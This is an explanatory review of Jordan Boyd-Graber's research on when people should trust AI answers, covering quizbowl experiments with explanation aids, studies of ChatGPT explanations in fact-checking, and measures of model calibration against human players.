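# Jordan Boyd-Graber's research on when people should trust AI answers

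## 2017 to 2022: testing explanations on trivia players

Jordan Boyd-Graber is an American computer scientist who works on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language). He worked at the University of Maryland from 2009 to 2014, then at the University of Colorado, and returned to Maryland in 2017. According to his CV, he has been a full professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore since 2026. For much of the past decade, he and his students have studied how people decide whether to use an AI system's answer when they don't know if it is right.

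AI answers usually appear with an *explanation*, which in this research means anything shown with the answer to help a person judge it, such as highlighted words, a source passage or a written argument. (The earliest papers call these "interpretations".) People who see an explanation can still make two kinds of error. *Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is failing to follow it when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. A confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, should help with both errors, but only if the system has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, when a well-calibrated system gives answers with 70% confidence, about seven in ten are right.

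The first two experiments, from 2019 and 2022, predate chatbots. Their AI systems could only pick an answer and point to existing text that supported it. The experiments matter now mainly for their method, which Boyd-Graber's group later applied to ChatGPT and its successors.

### Quizbowl

Both experiments used quizbowl, a trivia game that thousands of students play each year. Boyd-Graber has long been faculty adviser to Maryland's quizbowl club, according to *Can AI and People Play Nice*, an article in the university's magazine, Terp. In quizbowl, a moderator reads out a question of several sentences, and any player may interrupt, or "buzz", at any word to give an answer. The clues run from hard to easy, so one question about the Congo River opens with the nickname of its central basin, "the cuvette", which only someone who knows the river well will recognize.

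*Quizbowl* (2019), by Pedro Rodriguez, Shi Feng, Boyd-Graber and others, explains why this format suits comparisons between people and computers. The hard clues come first, so knowing them gives a player an advantage. The last clues are easy, so even a mediocre computer eventually answers most questions correctly, and researchers can track progress by how much earlier it does so.

National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), which supplies questions to tournaments, sets out the standard rules in its *Gameplay Rules* (2025). A correct answer earns 10 points, or 15 if it comes early enough, and the first team to interrupt with a wrong answer loses 5. The experiments used a simpler version, with 10 points for a correct answer and a 5-point penalty for a wrong early buzz. A player with probability *p* of being right therefore expects 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points from an early buzz, which is positive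 whenever *p* is above one third. The game thus rewards some gambling, which matters when judging who trusted the computer too much.

### The 2017 argument

Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Humans and Computers Working Together to Measure Machine Learning Interpretability*, a reprint of a 2017 essay, begins with a mistake he says he and other developers of topic models made. Topic models are programs that sort a large collection of documents into themes. Their developers offered them to lawyers and journalists as a way to understand such collections, but optimized them for held-out likelihood, which is roughly how well a model predicts documents it has not seen. In 2009, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether people could understand the themes and found that models with higher held-out likelihood tended to produce themes that were harder to understand.

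He saw the same thing about to happen with explanations of AI answers. He argued that engineers can optimize only what they can measure, and that the early work on explaining machine learning "ignore[d] utility". He proposed giving people an explanation during a task they already care about and seeing whether they do better with it.

The usual alternative is to ask whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. Boyd-Graber's essay mentions a well-known program that was meant to tell wolves from dogs but only detected whether there was snow in the background. An explanation that reveals this is faithful and useful to an engineer, but it may be of little use to someone who just wants to know what animal is in the picture. Conversely, an explanation could completely misdescribe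 how the model works and still nudge people toward right answers. Boyd-Graber's standard would count that as a success, and it is fair to be uncomfortable with this.

Part of his evidence that quizbowl could serve as the test came from an accident. His group's quizbowl program once played four former champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* before 600 high school students. The program took an early lead, but the organizers had projected its ranked list of guesses, with scores, where everyone could see it, and the champions learned to use the list to answer just before the program would. In a later match Ken Jennings, the *Jeopardy!* record holder, could not see the list, and the program did much better. The two matches had different opponents, so comparing them is a poor way to measure the size of the effect. But they suggest that people can quickly learn to tell, from a program's guesses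 and scores alone, when it is about to answer.

If opponents could exploit the display, teammates might too. Boyd-Graber proposed a "Centaur Quiz Bowl", after the chess tournaments in which a person and a computer play as one side. Quizbowl statisticians already estimate each player's worth with a regression, which predicts a team's winning margin from who was playing. He suggested entering the computer as one team member and the visual display of its reasoning as another. A good display would then earn good statistics, like a good player. (In chess the mixed teams were the best only for a while: by Terp's account, AI alone overtook them in the 2010s.)

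The proposal leaves open how a display improves a team's results. If the computer is more accurate than the player, a display that leads the player to accept every guess will raise the score, and so will one that helps the player tell good guesses from bad. The team's results cannot distinguish the two unless the experiment also records what happens when the computer is wrong, or what the computer would have scored by itself.

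### The 2019 experiment

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) turned the 2017 proposal into an experiment. Boyd-Graber and Feng, then his doctoral student, gave each human player a computer teammate. The question appeared word by word, and the computer updated its output every four words. The human decided when to buzz and what to answer.

Feng and Boyd-Graber deliberately chose an old-fashioned search engine for the computer. It compared the words of the question so far with Wikipedia pages and old quizbowl questions, giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection, and offered the label of the most similar document as its answer. The scoring is linear, so one can see exactly which words and documents produced the guess. Explanations of a neural network's guess are approximations, so if one failed, it might be because the players could not use it or because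 it was wrong about the network. The linear model ruled out the second possibility, which let Feng and Boyd-Graber focus on whether players could use the explanations. They lost little playing strength, since similar search-based systems did as well as neural ones at quizbowl at the time and had beaten top human players.

The players could see up to three aids:

- *Guesses*: the computer's ten best answers with their scores. The scores were not probabilities, but a wide gap between the top two usually meant a confident guess. In the Congo question the river scored 0.1987 and the runner-up, the Zambezi, 0.1121.
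- *Evidence*: snippets from the documents behind the top guess.
- *Highlights*: the words in the question that also mattered in those documents. When the evidence was on screen too, the same words lit up there.

Each aid could be on or off, which made eight combinations, including one with no aid. For every player and question, the software drew a combination at random, weighting each by *N* − *n*, where *n* is how often that player had already seen it and *N* is an eighth of the number of questions. This evened out each player's exposure to the combinations over time. Because quizbowl players differ greatly in skill, the design compares each player's results under different combinations.

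Feng and Boyd-Graber collected 160 questions that the quizbowl community had never seen. They recruited 40 enthusiasts from an online forum as experts and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Novices had to answer at least 20 questions and finish with a positive score. After dropping people who answered very few questions, the researchers had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. Seven experts played all 160 questions and supplied more than half of the expert data.

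To separate the effect of an aid from other factors, they fitted a linear regression that predicts whether an answer is correct. It has a coefficient for each player (skill), each question (difficulty), each of the eight combinations of aids, and the point at which the player buzzed, plus two for the strength of the competition in the experts' games. A positive coefficient for "evidence" means that answers were more often correct when the evidence was showing, with the other factors held constant. To test whether two aids helped more together than the sum of their separate effects, the researchers compared the coefficient for the pair, such as guesses and evidence, with the sum of the two individual coefficients.

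Highlights and evidence raised accuracy in both groups, but evidence helped novices most and highlights helped experts most. Experts also got an extra benefit from seeing highlights and evidence together, while novices did not. For novices, guesses and evidence together helped less than the sum of their separate effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect overload. Reading evidence means looking away from the question as it continues, and experienced players probably know when they can safely do so. Overall, the aids affected experts less than novices.

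The rankings for novices are somewhat uncertain because the regression fits about 200 coefficients to 600 answers, with roughly 75 novice answers for each combination of aids. The regression also holds the buzzing point fixed. If an aid leads a player to buzz early and miss, the aid's coefficient leaves out part of that harm, because the regression attributes it to the early buzz.

One question from the experts' games asked for an essay that inspired Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and whose author had refused to pay a poll tax in support of the Mexican-American War. The answer is "Civil Disobedience". The evidence panel showed a passage saying that Thoreau had refused to pay the tax because of the war and spent a night in jail, and it highlighted the words that the passage shared with the question. Eight of the twelve experts who answered were correct. Three who had the evidence answered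 correctly before half of the question had appeared, while the earliest correct answer without it came after 72% had appeared. This is close to the best case for an explanation, because a player who half remembers the story can check the passage against the clue in a second or two.

The other question asked for the man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander entitled "Ad Lectorem". The computer correctly guessed Copernicus. According to the passage it showed as evidence, the "Ad Lectorem" preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". This fits the clue, which attributes the preface to Osiander. But three experts who saw the passage rejected the guess and gave other answers, a clear case of underreliance. Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the word "not", which a hurried reader could take as a denial.

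### Did the novices trust the computer too much?

The most widely repeated result was that novices with aids buzzed at about the same point as experts but were less accurate. Without aids, novices buzzed much later. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that novices were "too trusting" of their teammate and played too aggressively for their skill. UMIACS, Boyd-Graber's institute at Maryland, generalized this in its announcement, *Boyd-Graber, Feng Present Paper on Machine Learning Interpretability at IUI 2019* (2019), saying that people unfamiliar with a task often trust algorithms too much.

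The software switched the aids on and off at random for each player, so the novices' earlier buzzing was an effect of the aids. It is harder to say whether they buzzed too early. Novices know less than experts, so they would be less accurate at any given point in the question whether or not they trusted the computer. Many of their earlier buzzes were also correct, especially with highlights.

The two groups also played under different conditions. Experts competed against each other in real time, which gave them a reason to hurry, because an opponent could end a question by answering correctly first. Novices played alone because the researchers thought the task was already taxing enough for them. They were paid workers with twenty questions to get through, and they needed only a positive total, which by the arithmetic above meant being right slightly more than a third of the time. A novice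 who took the computer's top guess early may have trusted it too readily, or may have made a sensible choice to finish the job quickly.

The paper reports timing and accuracy, but not how often players gave the computer's answer when it was wrong, which would be direct evidence of overreliance. It also does not establish which aid a player used. The aids had fixed places on the screen, so some got more attention than others, and Feng and Boyd-Graber had no eye tracker to record where players looked. They concluded that they could not infer causes from their data. That seems a little too modest, since random assignment does show the effect of *displaying* an aid, though not whether the player read it.

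The baseline was also a problem, because players saw no computer guess when all three aids were off. The measured benefit of "evidence" therefore included whatever players gained from a passage that gave the answer away, which could be most of the benefit for a novice. Overall, the study gives good evidence that aids change when people commit to an answer and that the same aid does not help everyone equally. The claim about novices' trust is plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

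### Choosing explanations by their results

No fixed screen will be right for everybody if highlights suit one player, evidence suits another, and too much of both confuses a third. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) used a program, the "selector," to choose which explanations to show each player for each new question. The selector learned from how the player then did. This took up the last step of Boyd-Graber's 2017 essay, where he hoped that a clear measure would allow algorithms to adapt their displays to people.

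The measure was "expected wins", which scores a correct answer by its chance of beating an opponent. Earlier researchers had estimated that chance from records of past games. Earlier answers score higher, so a correct answer is worth 0.3 halfway through the question and 0.05 at the end.

Before each question, the selector predicted the player's expected wins under every available combination of explanations. It based these predictions on the question's text, the computer's confidence in its guesses, how much text the highlights would cover, and the player's accuracy, usual buzzing point and average score so far. If the selector always picked the combination with the best prediction, it would never collect enough data on those it had hardly tried. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The selector used a standard method,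 LinUCB, which adds a larger bonus to more uncertain predictions and then picks the combination with the highest total. This leads it to test little-tried combinations early on, and the bonus shrinks as results come in.

Feng and Boyd-Graber fixed some problems with the 2019 design. The computer's best guess was now always visible, so any difference between conditions had to come from the explanations. The guesser was a neural network based on BERT, an early language model, and was about as accurate as the experts. They also added an aid called Autopilot, which turned the guess red when the computer would have buzzed, meaning that its top guess led the second by more than 0.05 in confidence. Highlights for the question and for the evidence were controlled separately, so there were twenty possible combinations.

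Twenty crowdworkers played 60 questions each, alone. Twenty experts played a live tournament of 144 new questions in three rooms, with the best players in each room moving up after every round and the weakest moving down. The study compared the selector with four other conditions for human players: no explanations, all explanations, Autopilot only, and a random choice for each question. The experts had no condition without explanations because the recruiting post had promised them explanations. In a sixth condition, Autopilot played by itself. The 2017 proposal had lacked this comparison, which shows how a player would score by obeying the computer every time.

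Experts did better with the selector than with any other setup, and better than the computer alone. The selector's lead over showing all explanations grew during the tournament. Crowdworkers gained much less from the selector. Without explanations, they did far worse than the computer alone. With the selector, they roughly matched it and did only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw all the explanations. Feng and Boyd-Graber show the scores as curves and give no figures for the gaps. The groups were also small, with twenty crowdworkers split across five conditions, or about four in each, so one very good player could move a curve.

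In both groups, players who had only Autopilot to help them did worse than Autopilot did alone, evidently because they overruled it. Feng and Boyd-Graber interpret this as a sign that the more varied explanations produced real teamwork, in which people knew when to follow the computer and when to use their own knowledge. That interpretation fits the experts, whose teams beat the machine. But crowdworkers who only matched the machine could have done so by copying it. And because the experts always saw the computer's guess, the tournament did not measure how much better they did with its help than without it.

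By the end of the experts' tournament, the selector showed question highlights most often, then evidence, then the list of alternative guesses. Feng and Boyd-Graber had reported the same order of usefulness in 2019. The selector favoured the list of alternatives at first and took about 60 questions to reach this order. The crowdworkers' session ended after 60 questions, so their selectors may have had little time to use what they had learned.

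The selector's reward did not depend on whether an explanation was true to the model. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledged this in a preprint's ethics statement, which the published version replaced with a different one. They wrote that it was "equally justifiable to interpret these so-called explanations as persuasions or even deceptions", since the model and its explanations work together to get the human to agree. The explanations in the study were still simple, consisting of coloured words, a few old quizbowl questions and a guess that turned red. The conference that published the study opened on December 7, 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write a fluent argument for any answer it gave.

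## 2023 and 2024: checking claims with ChatGPT's explanations

In the summer of 2023, Boyd-Graber and six colleagues, led by Chenglei Si of Stanford University, tested whether ChatGPT's written arguments help people decide if a claim is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used claims that people had written to deceive, and compared ChatGPT's arguments with the obvious alternative, a search engine, which finds sources and leaves people to read them.

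The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection that Boyd-Graber had helped to build. Crowdworkers wrote its claims from Wikipedia pages and tried to fool other crowdworkers who had to judge them. Si and colleagues drew 200 claims, half of them true, and kept to claims that take at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check. One of them says that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. (It is true. The spacecraft was Voyager 2, and astronomers knew of 14 moons at the time of the study.)

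Eighty crowdworkers judged 20 claims each, with no time limit. Sixteen of them worked under each of five conditions:

- *No help*: the claim alone.
- *Passages*: the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system found in Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each.
- *Explanation*: a short paragraph in which ChatGPT said whether the claim was true and why.
- *Contrastive explanation*: two ChatGPT paragraphs side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.
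- *Passages and explanation*: both together, with citations in the explanation that pointed to the passages.

The paper gives the total as 1,500 judgments, but its own figures multiply to 1,600.

The model was GPT-3.5, which is very weak by today's standards. It wrote its explanations from the same ten passages that the other participants read, so each explanation summarized the search results and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time with the passages and 59.5% without them.

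People without help were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, a difference well within chance. People with explanations were faster, averaging 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for people with passages. But ChatGPT itself was right 78% of the time, so anyone who had copied its verdicts would have beaten the average of both groups.

### When ChatGPT was wrong

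Si and colleagues then separated the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. This gives the following accuracies:

| What people saw | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The columns sort the claims by ChatGPT's single explanation, even for people who never saw it. Everyone did worse on the claims in the right-hand column, so those were probably harder to begin with.

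People who read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT gave the wrong answer 65% of the time. There were only two possible answers, and people with no help got 51% of the same claims wrong, so the wrong explanations increased the error rate by about 14 points. Compared with people who had passages, the increase was 19 points.

The explanations also had some value as evidence, because they raised agreement with ChatGPT's verdict more when it was right (from 61% to 87%) than when it was wrong (from 51% to 65%). Still, participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones seldom seemed odd to them. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

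Participants who resisted a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim, written in deliberately flowery language, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false but explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York. Participants who rejected a correct explanation mostly relied on guesses and personal knowledge. One had toured Alcatraz and believed they remembered hearing that inmates could earn time in a music room, which was false.

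These numbers come from small samples. With 20 claims each and an error rate of 22%, each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations, for a total of about 70 judgments per condition. The paper reports the 14-point drop as significant. A rough check using its printed averages and standard deviations puts the drop right at the usual threshold for significance, and that requires a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the explanation could only do harm. The evidence for the 19-point gap with passages is stronger.

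### Two remedies and their costs

The contrastive explanation was the first attempt to reduce overreliance. ChatGPT no longer gave a verdict, so readers had to weigh two arguments. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right. Both changes were significant. Because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, the losses outweighed the gains. Weighting the two results by that rate gives an overall accuracy of about 69% for contrastive explanations, below both single explanations and passages.

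The fall came partly from ChatGPT's ability to argue for false claims. One was that the baseball manager Joe Torre had won four World Series with the New York Yankees and ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. He ranks fifth. ChatGPT gave the correct rank when it argued against the claim, but when it argued in favour, it repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. Readers who saw only these two paragraphs had two confident accounts of the same source and couldn't look it up.

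Participants mostly went by which side seemed stronger. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both paragraphs supported the same answer. This clue is useful, but it appears only when ChatGPT fails to argue for the side it was assigned.

The other remedy was to show the passages along with the explanation. People were then right 87% of the time when ChatGPT was right, the same as with the explanation alone, and 43% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 35% with the explanation alone. According to the paper's introduction, both remedies "significantly reduce over-reliance on wrong AI explanations," but according to its results section, the rise from 35% to 43% was not significant (p = 0.15). People also took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation no longer saved any time. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, they did worse than people who had only the passages (54%). The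 study had too few participants to rule out either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

### How good does the model have to be?

People were more accurate with explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and less accurate when it was wrong, so the better choice depends on how often the model is right. If it is right on a share *a* of claims and the accuracies in the table stay fixed, people with explanations score 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) and people with passages score 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*). The two scores are equal when 0.08*a* = 0.19(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 0.19/0.27, or about 70%. This calculation uses the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper. ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims, slightly above that level, which fits the near tie in the averages.

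If the model were right 95% of the time, the same formulas would put readers' accuracy at 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. The main problem would then be underreliance, because readers would reject a correct explanation on about 12% of all claims and accept a wrong one on about 3%. They would be much more accurate if they always accepted the model's answer.

There are several reasons to doubt that the accuracies would stay fixed. The simplest is that people who read only passages never see the model's output, so a better model cannot raise their score on the same claims. Holding their accuracy at 73% moves the break-even point to about 73%. The estimate is also sensitive to noise. If the true advantage of a right explanation over passages were 4 points instead of 8, the break-even point would be 83%.

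A bigger problem is that the 35% comes from GPT-3.5's mistakes, many of which were easy to spot. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are likely to be subtler and to concern harder claims. Readers may also check less as models improve. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on the time that AI saves, predicts this for workers who have a realistic idea of a model's error rate, and predicts that they will miss about as many errors as before.

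That prediction depends on people knowing how good the model is, and they may not find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the good assistant 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the good assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. People who check claims online rarely get such feedback, so their trust could remain too high or too low long after the models change.

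### Independent tests

Other researchers soon found that wrong AI verdicts also mislead people about claims from outside FoolMeTwice. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with an AI fact-check. The AI correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet people became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did help. The AI made people doubt true headlines that it had mislabelled as false and more inclined to believe false headlines that it was unsure about. The 90% covers only false headlines, so it can't be compared directly with the break-even point, but the study does show that a high accuracy figure alone is a poor guide to whether a tool will help.

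*On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) also found that wrong AI labels misled crowdworkers. Participants were less confident when they made mistakes by relying on the AI, which suggests that some followed it despite having doubts.

Si and colleagues showed people both ChatGPT's verdict and its argument, or neither, so they could not separate the effects of the two. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They always showed their 308 participants an AI's answer to a hard yes-or-no or two-choice question, and varied whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The answers were right half the time.

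People often agreed with an answer even without an explanation, 67% of the time when it was right and 78% when it was wrong. (Agreement with wrong answers was higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.) Adding an explanation raised agreement to 78% for right answers and 83% for wrong ones. Adding links instead raised agreement with right answers to 73% and cut agreement with wrong answers to 68%. With both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was 77%, so the explanation undid most of the benefit of the links.

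The links helped even though people opened one only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. Some said they found answers with links more credible. This is worrying because the researchers had chosen real, mostly accurate links, and a model that invents its sources might gain the same credibility. Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%, against 83% for consistent explanations), much like the readers who caught ChatGPT's mistake about Hughes.

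*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, is the closest parallel to the 2024 study. It had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles; 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved passages, and a third had an AI explanation. People with explanations were fastest, taking 25 seconds per answer, against 33 with passages and 46 with the article. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with explanations accepted far more of the wrong facts. Judging from the printed averages, they accepted roughly 60% of the wrong facts, against about 20% for people with passages.

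The design probably exaggerated this. The instructions described the explanation as a check by a different AI, but the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer it was given. A reader could reasonably take the explanation for a second opinion.

The same break-even calculation gives about 75% for explanations against links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and about 74% for explanations against passages in the Australian one. The tasks and models differed, and three rough estimates could be close by luck. But the similar results make it more plausible that the 70% in the 2024 study was not a fluke of testing only 16 people per condition. They also suggest that when a model is reliable, explanations can help people more on average than links or passages, while still making the model's errors harder to catch.

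*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked whether these cases met a list of requirements, and the AI did better than unassisted humans on every requirement. Reviewers who had the AI's help caught most of its bad recommendations, and its correct advice helped them more than overreliance hurt them.

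Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) also tested contrastive explanations, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Based on the published figures, people rejected 53% of the wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, 42% when they saw only an argument in favour, and 47% when they saw no argument. They accepted 68%, 75% and 61% of the right answers, respectively. As in the 2024 study, people who saw two-sided arguments rejected more wrong answers but accepted fewer right ones than people who saw one-sided arguments, though the differences were smaller. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with two-sided arguments. The paper's claim that this was the only format that truly helped people tell right from wrong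 is too strong, because showing the model's raw reasoning gave the same overall accuracy (60.4%) and there were only 25 people per condition.

Every contrastive explanation requires a model to argue for something false, and models are good at it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 3,996 Americans and found that GPT-4o could increase belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it could reduce it. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase by about two-thirds and left the reduction roughly intact. The same instruction might have stopped ChatGPT from wrongly putting Joe Torre in third place, and the weakness of the remaining argument would have helped readers judge the claim.

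### Can explanations reduce overreliance?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the discouraging results come from a narrow choice of tasks. They say people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, many will skip both and accept the answer. An explanation that makes checking much easier should therefore reduce overreliance.

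They tested this by giving mazes to 731 people. An AI suggested an exit and explained its answer by highlighting a path from the start. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, which people could solve without much trouble, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance. The same path written out as "left, up, right" did not, because following it took too much work. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the theory predicts. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people tested accepted a wrong answer.

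Errors are unusually easy to spot in a maze test, because a wrong explanation always shows a path crossing a wall. Readers could check ChatGPT's paragraph on Joe Torre only against something outside it, so the paragraph reduced the effort of reaching an answer but not of checking it.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) turn this into a general rule that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Whether it truthfully describes the model's reasoning matters much less. They searched 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers for cases in which a person and an AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. They found five in which the improvement could be attributed to the explanation, including Feng and Boyd-Graber's quizbowl work, and in all five the explanation allowed people to check the answer. Fok and Weld classified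 the tasks themselves, knowing how the experiments had turned out, so the classification supports their rule but doesn't really test it. ChatGPT's explanations did not meet the same standard of beating both the person and the AI in 2024, since people who read them scored 74% and the model alone scored 78%.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual practice of measuring overreliance by how each decision turned out. They would instead consider whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better. Someone who would be right 59% of the time alone, and who knows that ChatGPT is right 78% of the time, has good reason to follow it unless something looks wrong, though they will sometimes be misled. On this view, part of the overreliance in the table results from a sensible policy. But the policy is sensible only if the person knows roughly how often ChatGPT is right, and the participants'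 comments suggest that many judged its answers by how convincing the text sounded.

If ease of checking matters most, explanations should do little harm when people can easily see the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, along with two source documents they could open in the same window with a click. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. People accepted 39% of wrong verdicts when an explanation justified the verdict and 36% when there was no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. However, those given explanations opened fewer documents. The task also made caution easy, because people who didn't want to use the AI's verdict could choose to "do more research" without having to do any.

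## 2025: whether confidence and user preference are good guides

Many people who read ChatGPT's explanations in the 2024 study judged them by how convincing they sounded. An accurate confidence score would give them a better guide. Developers also need a guide, and they usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. In 2025, Boyd-Graber and his students tested both guides in separate papers. They examined whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and whether people prefer the answers that help them.

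The group had already found a flaw in the most common measure of calibration, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Si, Min and colleagues (2022) showed in *Re-Examining Calibration* that a system that is right 35% of the time can score very well by giving every answer 35% confidence, which doesn't help users decide which answers to believe. When 20 people judged a system's answers, they did best with an all-or-nothing confidence score that scored worst on the usual measure.

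### People against models at quizbowl

Quizbowl players show their confidence by when they buzz. They are too confident if they buzz early and miss, and not confident enough if they know the answer but stay silent. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used this to compare people with language models. Experienced quizbowl writers and editors produced 243 questions. Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7B) played 93 matches, 55 of them between people and a model. The matches yielded 1,749 data points on when teams buzzed and whether they were right.

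Language models don't interrupt, so Sung and colleagues worked out in advance when each model would buzz. They cut each question into clues of about 13 words and, after each clue, asked the model for its best guess given all the clues so far. They computed a confidence score for each guess from the probabilities the model gave to its words, and the model buzzed at the first clue where the score passed a fixed threshold. For the GPT models, the threshold was a log probability of −0.03, or a probability of about 97% for the whole answer. They set the thresholds using an earlier contest between expert players and ChatGPT, aiming to give each model the best chance of answering correctly before an average player.

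One question gave clues to Van Gogh's self-portraits, such as the one of a man in a fur-brimmed hat with a picture of geishas behind him. GPT-4o buzzed early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The human team waited and answered correctly.

Because a tournament doesn't record what silent players are thinking, Sung and colleagues also surveyed 15 players, who wrote down a guess after every clue and marked whether they would buzz. Most of them were less accurate than the best models for most of a question. But when their guess was right, they were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, while the models stayed below 45%. The players were also generally less likely than the models to buzz on a wrong guess. Sung and colleagues concluded that people were less accurate than the best models but generally better calibrated.

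The choice of threshold cannot explain both gaps, because a lower threshold would have made the models buzz on more of their wrong guesses as well as more of their right ones. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that the players were better at telling when they knew the answer. It is weaker evidence about calibration in the strict sense, because a yes-or-no decision to buzz gives no percentage to compare with accuracy.

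The questions were also written to be hard for the models. Writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence. They were instructed to keep it wrong until the last two sentences and encouraged to use clues that drew confident wrong guesses. Nobody tuned the questions to make people overconfident. The gap also did not hold for every model. GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human teams in every subject, while GPT-4 had a worse one.

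### What CalScore rewards

Sung and colleagues also proposed a measure of calibration error, CalScore, that takes human performance into account. For one question it is

CalScore = 1 − r(E[(1 − h)·g·c])

- *c* is the model's confidence in its guess after a given clue, from 0 to 1.
- *g* is 1 if that guess is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- *h* is the share of human teams that have already answered correctly, so 1 − *h* gives more weight to the early clues, where people can't yet correct the model.
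- E is the average over the question's clues.
- *r* rescales that average from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. The paper's appendix gives it as r(x) = (σ(x) − σ(−1)) / (σ(1) − σ(−1)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Clue | *h* | Guess | *c* | (1 − *h*)·*g*·*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | wrong | 0.6 | −0.600 |
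| 2 | 0.25 | right | 0.4 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.75 | right | 0.9 | 0.225 |

The last column averages −0.025, which *r* converts to 0.49, so CalScore is 0.51. Without the human weighting, the average would be 0.233 and the error 0.37. The model gave its best answer when most teams already knew it, so that answer received little credit.

The paper's description of *h* and its calculation can give different values. The paper describes *h* as the share of teams that have answered correctly, but gives the calculation as correct human buzzes divided by all human buzzes so far. If only one of ten teams has buzzed, and it was right, *h* is 0.1 by the description and 1 by the calculation.

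Based on the confidence that models stated in words, GPT-4 scored 0.588, GPT-4o 0.604 and Mistral 0.881. All six models that Sung and colleagues scored, including three Llama models, had higher errors with the human weighting than without it. They interpret this as a sign that CalScore detects errors that other measures miss. However, some of the increase is built into the weighting, because a model that was right at every clue with full confidence would have zero error without it but an error above zero as soon as any team had answered.

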